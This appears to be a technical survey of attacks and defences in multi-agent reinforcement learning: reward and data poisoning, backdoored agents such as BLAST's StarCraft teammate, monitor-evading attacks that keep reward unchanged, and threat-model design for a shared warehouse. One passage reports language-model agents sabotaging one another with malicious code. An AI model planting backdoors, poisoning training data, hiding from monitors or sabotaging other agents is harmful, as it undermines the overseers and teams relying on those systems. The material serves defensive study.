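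For a finite game in which every player has at least two strategies, the lowest price of an outcome $z$ is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big(U_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - U_i(z_i, z_{-i})\big),$$

where $U_i$ is player $i$'s payoff. Each term is the most that a player could gain by leaving $z$ alone. An outcome is therefore free exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. In the example with L and R, (R, R) was an equilibrium from the start, so its price is 0. Keeping the agents at (L, R) would cost $2 + 4 = 6$ per round, because the first agent could gain 2 by switching and the second could gain 4.

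This amount applies when the outside party can only add rewards. An attacker who can also lower them could get (L, R) without adding any, by lowering the reward for every alternative below 0. But negative rewards would look suspicious in a game that never had any.

### What the attacker pays while agents learn

A learning agent can't respond to a promised reward because it learns an action's reward only by trying it. The attacker therefore pays for these trials even if the final outcome is free. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (Ma, Wu and Zhu, 2021) calculates this cost for "no-regret" learners, whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero. An agent's regret is the amount by which its total reward falls short of what the best single action would have earned against the same play by the others.

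If the target outcome gives every player a reward between the lowest and highest possible, the attacker can leave those rewards unchanged and make each player's target action better than any other. For a standard learning algorithm, the total change the attacker makes to the rewards then grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds, so training for a hundred times as many rounds raises this limit only about tenfold.

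The table shows two of their simulations. In the prisoner's dilemma, the designer is a mafia boss who wants both prisoners to stay silent. In rock-paper-scissors, the designer wants one player to always choose rock and the other to always choose paper.

| Rounds | Prisoner's dilemma: target played | Cost per round | Rock-paper-scissors: target played | Cost per round |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10,000 | 85% | 0.71 | 34% | 1.7 |
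| 100,000 | 94% | 0.28 | 60% | 1.2 |
| 1 million | 98% | 0.09 | 76% | 0.73 |
| 10 million | 99% | 0.03 | 88% | 0.40 |

Rock-paper-scissors is harder because the rock player loses every round at the target, and the designer can't make any alternative look worse than losing. Instead, the designer has to make this loss look milder, by an amount that shrinks over time, and so incurs a cost even when the players do what it wants. A version that reported only ordinary wins and losses worked almost as well, reaching 88% at a cost of 0.41 per round.

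### Why changing only actions or only rewards can fail

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) extends the problem to Markov games, where an action also affects later states. The attacker sits between the agents and the environment. It sees states, actions and rewards, and can replace an action before the environment receives it or a reward before the agent does. An attack counts as efficient and successful if both the total amount of tampering and the number of departures from the target policy grow more slowly than training time.

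Such an attacker has to leave the agents alone when they follow the target, because otherwise the total amount of tampering would grow with every step. Because of this restriction, each method can fail by itself. Suppose rewards must stay between 0 and 1, and an agent gets 0.1 for following the target.

An attacker who only replaces actions can only swap one real outcome for another. If a reward of 0.1 is already the worst the agent can get, no swap can punish the agent for leaving the target.

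An attacker who can only change rewards can cut the immediate reward for deviating from the target policy to 0, but cannot change which state the deviation leads to. Suppose following the target gives the agent 0.1 now and leads to a state where following it gives another 0.1, while deviating gives 0 now but leads to a state where following the target gives 0.9. The agent then earns 0.2 by following the target throughout and 0.9 by deviating first. The attacker could lower the rewards in the better state, but if play also reaches that state by chance, it would have to change them on every visit.

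The combined attack removes both obstacles. When an agent departs from the target, the attacker replaces its action with the target action and sets its reward to 0. The next state is then the same whatever the agent chose, and only the target pays anything. This needs no prior knowledge of the environment or the learning algorithm, but the target must pay every agent more than 0. Liu and Lai prove that the expected cost is at most

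$$\frac{2m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}},$$

where $m$ is the number of agents, $\mathcal{R}(T)$ limits each agent's regret over $T$ steps, and $R_{\min}$ is the smallest reward that the target pays. With two agents, $R_{\min} = 0.1$ and a regret of $\sqrt{T}$, the limit is 40,000 for a million steps, or 0.04 per step. For 100 million steps it is 400,000, or 0.004 per step. Better learners are cheaper to attack, because they stop trying other actions sooner.

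If the attacker knows only its own reward and not which policy would maximise it, it first has to experiment by taking over the agents' actions. Against one learning algorithm, the total amount of tampering grows with the number of episodes to the power 2/3, so a thousand times as many episodes require about a hundred times as much tampering.

Liu and Lai also show that replacing actions alone is enough if every state has a joint action that is worse than the target for all agents. In a team with a shared reward, this condition holds unless the target is already the team's worst choice in some state. It never holds in a two-player zero-sum game, where no outcome is worse than the target for both players, so the guarantee doesn't cover those games.

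### Poisoned records

Agents can also learn offline, from a fixed record of earlier play. The attacker then edits the record once, and every changed entry counts toward the total change in rewards, including entries about actions that the agents will never take. Suppose a record contains each of the four joint actions with L and R 100 times. To make R the better choice for each agent whatever the other does, the attacker has to close a gap of 4 for each agent in 100 entries, a total change of just over 800. In the live game, the total was zero for the same outcome.

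*Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2022) studies this attack in general-sum games. The attacker makes each agent's target action its best choice whatever the others do, in every game that fits the poisoned data. The attacker doesn't need to know the learning algorithm, but the dataset must include every joint action for every state and time step, or the attack will fail on some learners. For the datasets hardest to poison, the total change to the rewards must be at least proportional to $nA^{n-1}$ for $n$ agents with $A$ actions each. With two actions, this factor is 4 for two agents and 5,120 for ten.

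In two-player zero-sum games, the attacker can meet a weaker condition. If each player would do strictly worse by switching alone from a pair of fixed actions, that pair is the only equilibrium. This is not true in general-sum games, where (L, L) and (R, R) are both strict equilibria of the original example. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) uses the zero-sum result to calculate attacks that need smaller changes to the rewards.

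One example is a record of five rounds of rock-paper-scissors in which at least one player chose rock each time. The attacker wants both players to learn to choose rock, so it changes the two rounds of rock against paper so that paper seems to lose by 0.01 instead of winning by 1. The total change is 2.02, compared with 4 for a simpler attack that makes paper lose by a full point. Both players then learn to play rock every time, which makes them as exploitable as possible.

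An attacker who edits data generally cannot fake an equilibrium in which players choose at random, because the exact probabilities depend on tiny differences in reward and learners estimate rewards only roughly. This helps the defender a little, because faked data will generally point to a fixed action, and data that suggests always playing rock should raise suspicion. An attacker who sets the payoffs does not face this limit if the players are told them exactly. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) proves that in a one-round zero-sum game, this attacker can make a chosen pair of strategies the only equilibrium if and only if both strategies use the same number of actions. The attacker can also choose who wins on average and by how much, as long as the average payoff lies strictly between the lowest and highest allowed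 payoffs.

### Backdoors in contests and in teams

A backdoored policy plays normally until the trigger appears, so ordinary test games reveal little. In a competitive game, the victim observes its opponent's moves, so a sequence of legal moves can serve as the trigger. BACKDOORL, a 2021 attack, uses this kind of trigger, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's sensors after training.

The attacker may not need access to the victim's data or rewards. *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) presents SCAB, an attack in which the attacker supplies a ready-made agent for others to train with. This agent plants the backdoor using only legal moves, so the attack is related to opponent shaping. SCAB worked in both competitive and cooperative games, and it reduced the victim's performance more when the victim and attacker were teammates. However, a teammate who stops cooperating is easier to notice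 than an opponent who plays to win.

In a cooperative team, one backdoored member can bring down the rest. Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *BLAST*, retrained one member of a trained StarCraft team and left the others unchanged. The trigger is a short series of movements by an enemy unit near that member, and it appeared in only 2% to 5% of training episodes. The table shows win rates for two of the three learning methods they tested:

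| Battle | Learning method | Original team | Backdoored team, no trigger | Backdoored team, trigger |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Eight marines per side | QMIX | 96.8% | 93.5% | 4.6% |
| Eight marines per side | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% |
| Three marines per side | QMIX | 98.3% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Three marines per side | MAPPO | 97.5% | 94.1% | 13.2% |
| Two Stalkers and three Zealots per side | QMIX | 95.9% | 92.8% | 1.9% |
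| Two Stalkers and three Zealots per side | MAPPO | 97.9% | 90.8% | 16.7% |

After the trigger, the backdoored soldier left the fight but stayed within its teammates' view. Some teammates moved to bad positions, and the team no longer concentrated its fire. The battles with eight marines are better evidence that the soldier influenced its teammates, because the tests with disabled units showed that a team of three can rarely win without one of its members.

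Without the trigger, the backdoor lowered these teams' performance by between 3 and 7 percentage points. A buyer who had never seen the original team would have no reason to notice the drop.

### Defences against poisoned data

The reward structure allows some checks for tampering. Teammates with a shared reward should receive the same number, so comparing their rewards would expose the attack with L and R, which gives one agent 5 and the other 0. In a zero-sum game, the rewards should sum to zero. A careful attacker can pass both checks. It could lower the shared reward for (L, L) from 4 to −1, which also makes R the better choice in every case. Some of Ma and colleagues' designs keep a zero-sum game zero-sum. Mixed-motive games have no fixed relationship between rewards to check.

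A learner can also try to tolerate bad data. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, assume that an attacker replaces a fraction $\epsilon$ of the records. They measure the result by how much the two players could gain in total by switching to best responses, which is the sum of their exploitabilities. No method can guarantee a total below a certain multiple of

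$$H d\,\epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a game and $d$ is the number of features that describe it. More data doesn't remove this error if the corrupted share stays the same.

Their own methods come close to this limit if the data cover the game well. At a minimum, the original data must cover an equilibrium and what happens when either player leaves it. With only this minimum, the guaranteed error generally grows with $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so reducing the corrupted share from 4% to 1% halves the error instead of quartering it. Unless the data cover the whole game evenly, the learner must also know $\epsilon$, which a real defender rarely does.

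*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) gives similar bounds for general-sum games in which agents learn from people's preferences between recorded episodes. Because Nash equilibria are hard to compute in such games, the paper's faster method instead finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint plan that no agent would gain by rejecting before it learns its part.

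The general-sum guarantee protects less than the zero-sum one. A small error in a two-player zero-sum game means that each player keeps nearly all of its guaranteed return, but in a general-sum game it means only that no agent gains much by deviating alone. In the original game with L and R, (R, R) has an error of zero, although it gives half the reward of (L, L). A defence could therefore meet its guarantee in full while the team still plays the actions the attacker wanted.

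### Defences against backdoors

Most earlier defences look for unusual rewards or try to reconstruct the trigger, and then retrain the policy. In *BehaviorGuard*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out that rewards can look normal while a backdoor is active, and that triggers made of several moves are hard to reconstruct. Fang and colleagues tested two standard detectors that search a network's internal signals for anomalies, and neither could separate triggered samples from normal ones.

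BehaviorGuard instead monitors the policy's action probabilities during play. If $p_k$ is the current probability of action $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs, the basic score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \left(\frac{p_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2.$$

In the single-agent version, if the score stays too high for several steps, the defence can replace the policy's action with one typical of that point in clean runs. It needs no retraining, and Yu and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods in single-agent, competitive and cooperative tests.

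The warning sign of a backdoor depends on the setting. In a single-agent video game, backdoored policies' scores varied more than those of clean ones. In simulated sumo, clean policies varied a lot in response to their opponents, while backdoored ones were unusually uniform. A monitor tuned for one setting could therefore miss a backdoor in another.

The defence also requires records of clean behaviour, which someone who has only downloaded a suspicious policy may not have. Its alarm threshold is set so that about 5% of clean runs trigger a false alarm. An attacker who knows about the monitor could train the backdoor to keep its scores within the normal range, though this might make the backdoor less reliable.

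## How should a threat model be written and tested for a given system?

Someone protecting a system can write its threat model in six steps. The order matters because each step uses the results of the earlier ones.

1. List every agent and who owns it. Add anyone who doesn't take part but would bear the cost of a failure.
2. Write down each agent's reward as the deployed system calculates it, even if the system's label suggests something else.
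3. Place the attacker. It may be an opponent, a team member, an outsider or someone with access to training.
4. State the attacker's goal as a formula.
5. Fix what the attacker knows, and set a budget for what it can do.
6. Choose a measure of harm, and a baseline without an attacker.

### From owners to a formula

Ownership determines who can retrain or switch off an agent that misbehaves. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts systems by who governs the agents: one organisation, several organisations that share an environment under agreed rules, or no central authority. The report is about agents based on language models, but ownership also limits a company's control over another company's robots in a shared building.

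The second step can change the reward structure. In Simple Spread, a common benchmark for cooperative learning, several agents must cover a set of landmarks. As Gross and colleagues describe it, all agents share a penalty for leaving landmarks uncovered, but each also loses 1 point for every collision it is involved in. The designer chooses how to weight the two parts. The game is fully cooperative if only the shared part counts, but if collisions count too, an agent can protect its own reward by staying out of the way while the others cover the landmarks.

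The attacker's position depends on who can get into the system. For example, Peng and colleagues' neutral agents need an open environment where outsiders can add agents at any time, so a locked building would rule them out. If attackers could plausibly hold several positions, each position needs its own threat model.

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Zhu, Jiang and Kong, gives a good example of a goal written as a formula. Its teams share a reward but must also keep a separate safety cost low. The attacker slightly alters what $m$ of the agents observe. Let $\pi$ be the team's normal joint policy and $\tilde\pi$ its behaviour under attack, and let $J_R$ and $J_C$ be the expected totals of reward and safety cost. The attacker solves

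$$\max_{\delta}\; J_C(\tilde\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta^i\| \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; J_R(\tilde\pi) \ge J_R(\pi) - \eta,$$

where $\delta^i$ is the change to agent $i$'s observation and $\epsilon$ limits its size. The last condition keeps the loss of reward below $\eta$, so that someone who monitors only the reward notices nothing. Without it, the formula would describe a different attacker, one that doesn't mind wrecking the task in plain view.

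This attacker can read the full state and the agents' networks. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) defends such generous assumptions as giving an upper limit on the threat. This holds only if the test finds the best attack possible with that knowledge.

A threat model should also list what it leaves out. *BE-CTDE* (2026), which proposes a way to train teams that include unreliable members, does this well. Its threat model allows some agents to block others, occupy another agent's goal or repeat the same movement. It assumes genuine sensor data and an honest training coordinator, and it excludes fake identities, forged sensor records and secret collusion. A buyer worried about forged records can therefore tell that the experiments didn't cover them.

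### Which measure fits which rewards

| Reward structure | Measure of harm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | Exploitability, or a trained attacker's win rate if nobody can calculate exploitability | Weaknesses that the attacker didn't find, and harm to people outside the game |
| Shared reward | Drop in the team's return compared with runs without an attacker | Harm that the reward doesn't count, and which member caused the drop |
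| Team-versus-team | Drop in return against an opposing team that trains against the victims | Traitors and leaked plans, unless the test includes them |
| Mixed-motive | The victim's loss and the attacker's gain | Harm to third agents |

Tests in mixed-motive games need to measure both the victim's loss and the attacker's gain. The victim's loss alone doesn't show whether the attacker profits and so has a reason to continue. The attacker's gain may come from honest cooperation that helped both sides.

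These measures are usually averages, which can hide rare disasters. A team that loses 1 point in each of 100 episodes has the same average as a team that loses 100 points in one episode and none in the other 99, but the second team may have wrecked a robot.

### A team whose reward held up while its safety failed

Zhu and colleagues tested four methods for training safe teams. In their most detailed test, six agents jointly control two simulated robot hands that turn objects around. The safety cost rises by 1 whenever one particular finger moves beyond its permitted range. The table shows average reward and safety cost per episode when the attacker alters the observations of three agents. The attack and the random noise had the same size limit, $\epsilon = 0.06$.

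| Training method | No attack: reward, cost | Random noise: reward, cost | Attack: reward, cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MAPPO-Lag | 619, 0.0 | 597, 0.0 | 627, 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 633, 7.2 | 610, 8.1 | 635, 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543, 26.9 | 502, 46.9 | 552, 46.8 |
| MACPO | 526, 66.1 | 497, 128.8 | 538, 129.8 |

The attack raised the safety cost for all four methods, while the average reward went up slightly. Testing only the shared reward would have missed the harm and might even have suggested an improvement. Reward and cost can rise together because the actions with the highest reward are often close to a safety limit.

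For HASAC-Lag and MACPO, random noise was about as harmful as the attack, so these two teams were fragile even without a clever opponent. The attack was harder to detect than the noise, which lowered the teams' rewards by 5% to 8%. Even those drops were smaller than the reported spread in rewards of about 50 points, so a monitor might need many episodes to notice them.

The safety cost can also miss harm. In a second environment, agents control parts of a robot running through a corridor with moving obstacles. Coming too close to an obstacle adds to the cost, but the walls don't. An attack that pushed the robot against a wall could therefore look harmless by both measures.

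Zhu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the damage. If the attacker alters the observations of $m$ agents for one step, the expected safety cost rises by at most

$$2m^2\,\epsilon\,L\,c\left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

Here $L$ measures how strongly a changed observation affects an agent's choices, $c$ limits how much one agent can affect the safety cost, $p$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state next, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The number of agents enters twice because altering more observations makes the team more likely to act differently, and the change in cost can be larger when more agents act differently.

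Tripling the number of affected agents from one to three raises this limit ninefold, whereas tripling $\epsilon$ only triples it. The measured damage grew much more slowly. With MAPPO-Lag, the cost was 8.3 for one agent, 10.7 for two and 21.4 for three. With MACPO, the increase over normal play rose only from 40 to 64. The limit therefore doesn't predict how much damage a real attack will do. Larger changes to the observations didn't always do more damage, so a tester should try several values of $\epsilon$ and several numbers of affected agents, not just the largest.

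It is hard to say whether this attacker is too strong or too weak. It knows far more than most real attackers would, and it needed about 0.6 seconds to compute each step, which is too slow for many robots. But the researchers chose the affected agents at random, and an attacker who could pick the most useful three might do more harm. As defences, they suggest monitoring safety cost as well as reward, and comparing the cost the agents' networks predict with the actual cost.

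### Failures without an attacker

Standen and colleagues define an attack as an intentional manipulation, but test results do not show whether someone caused a failure intentionally. A tester therefore needs to know how often the system fails when no one is attacking it.

Gross and colleagues measured how often trained teams fail when undisturbed in several small cooperative games, using 25,000 episodes per environment. They counted an episode as a failure if its reward was more than two standard deviations below the team's average, and the teams failed in 0% to 5.6% of episodes. A team that normally fails 5% of the time has about a 6% chance of failing nine or more times in 100 runs without an attacker, so nine failures in 100 runs under attack would be weak evidence of harm.

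A threshold on reward also misses many collisions. In a further analysis, Gross and colleagues labelled roughly the worst 5% of episodes by reward as failures and looked for collisions in Simple Spread. For teams whose members had trained separate networks, collisions occurred in 47.6% of the failures and 21.7% of the other episodes. Since the other episodes are about 19 times as common, roughly nine out of ten episodes with a collision were not labelled failures. The likely reason is that collisions did not reduce these agents' reward, since the average rewards in the main tests match the setting in which only the shared part of the reward counts.

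In another game, a "speaker" has to guide a "listener" to the right landmark. Even in episodes classified as normal, the listener ended up nearest to a wrong landmark about 64% of the time. A threshold based on a team's own record will make a consistently poor team look sound, so the baseline should also count specific events, such as collisions or wrong destinations.

A second baseline, in which a single agent does the whole task, can separate poor coordination from a task that is simply hard. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language-model agents 652 programming tasks in which each agent added one feature to the same program. The pairs' success rate was on average 30% lower than that of a single agent adding both features, although nobody was trying to disrupt them. Those models date from 2025, and some newer ones work together better, so a baseline from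 one model can't be reused for its successor. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), only the newest model tested on a large software project, Sonnet 5, both shared code widely and got most of its changes accepted.

Runs with and without an attacker should be otherwise identical. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* (2026) recommends paired runs with the same model, and compares any effect with the ordinary variation between such runs. For robots, this means running each combination of starting positions and random seed twice, once with the attacker and once without.

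The rewards also affect which failures to expect. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes how the Cooperative AI Foundation divides them into miscoordination between agents with the same goal, conflict between agents with different goals, and unwanted collusion. Some of these failures look like attacks. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that shared a job queue flooded it with 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. In another, three agents were told to rewrite the same software in different programming languages. Each soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose, and they began to sabotage one another with malicious code. The cause was their incompatible instructions, which a careful second step would have uncovered before anyone searched for an attacker.

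### Two firms in one warehouse

Suppose two firms, A and B, run delivery robots in the same warehouse, and A wants a threat model. The list of owners contains A, B and the owner of the warehouse. A can retrain its own robots but not B's. It can also exclude B's data from its training, but B's robots would still be in the warehouse. *BE-CTDE* notes the same limitation in its own defence.

Two robots often meet at a narrow aisle, where each can wait or go. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes earns 6 for its firm and the one that waits earns 2. If both wait, they lose time and earn 3 each. If both go, they also earn 3 each, but they crash and cause damage of 4.

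The rewards depend on the contract. If the firms share profits, each receives half of the total earnings after damage is deducted. If they share only the cost of collisions, each keeps its own earnings and pays half of the damage. Under the third contract, they compete for a fixed pool of eight orders, each worth 1, and the warehouse owner pays for crashes. Orders stay in the pool until a robot fetches them, so delays affect who gets them but not how many there are.

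| A's robot | B's robot | Shared profits (A, B) | Fixed pool of orders (A, B) | Shared collision costs (A, B) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Waits | Waits | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| Goes | Waits | 4, 4 | 6, 2 | 6, 2 |
| Waits | Goes | 4, 4 | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |
| Goes | Goes | 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |

Firms that take turns going first average 4 each under all three contracts, a convenient baseline. Firm A also has to specify what an attacker knows and can do. It might assume that Firm B's staff can watch A's robots and learn their habits but can't read their networks, and that B's robots make only permitted moves. A would need a separate threat model for an outsider who tampers with sensors.

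When the firms share profits, firm B can't gain by harming A, so the main threats to A are a hijacked robot or an outsider. The attacker's goal is to minimise the shared return. If A's robot always goes first, a hijacked B robot can go too, and the return falls from 4 to 1. A can limit the loss by having its robot go at random a quarter of the time and wait otherwise. The average return is then $\tfrac{3}{4}\times 4 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 1 = 3.25$ if the other robot goes, and $\tfrac{3}{4}\times 3 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 4 = 3.25$ if it waits.

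A poor return doesn't prove there was an attack. Two loyal robots that haven't agreed on a rule, and that each go half the time, average a return of only 3, which is less than A can guarantee against a hostile robot.

When the firms compete for a fixed pool of orders, the payoffs always add up to 8, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, and B's robots are opponents that try to maximise B's orders. The right measure is exploitability. A robot that always waits gets 2 against an opponent that always goes, instead of the 4 it could guarantee, so its exploitability is 2. A robot that always goes has an exploitability of zero. If both firms use robots with zero exploitability, the robots crash at every meeting and the warehouse owner pays 4 each time. The owner would need a different threat model that measures harm by its repair bill.

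If the owner makes firms A and B split the damage from collisions, their interests partly agree, because both want to avoid a crash. A's threat model then has to state what B wants. A selfish B robot maximises its own payoff, while a spiteful one minimises A's. Either kind goes when A's robot waits. When A's robot goes, the selfish robot waits, because it gets a payoff of 2 by waiting and 1 by crashing, while the spiteful robot goes and accepts the crash. A could therefore test B by having its own robot go occasionally. One crash would not prove that B is spiteful, since B may be trying to teach A's robots to give way, or its designers may have assumed that their robots had priority.

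Recording both firms' results helps to separate these cases, because A's loss is similar in each. If B always goes and A gives in, A loses 2 compared with taking turns and B gains 2, so B has a good reason to continue. If both go, each loses 3.

On A's turn, B earns 2 by waiting and at most 6 by going, so a fine of more than 4 for going out of turn would deter a selfish firm. The fine would not deter someone who has hijacked B's robot and doesn't care about B's profits. To stop that attacker, the warehouse needs a barrier at the aisle or a switch that lets the warehouse's owner stop any robot.
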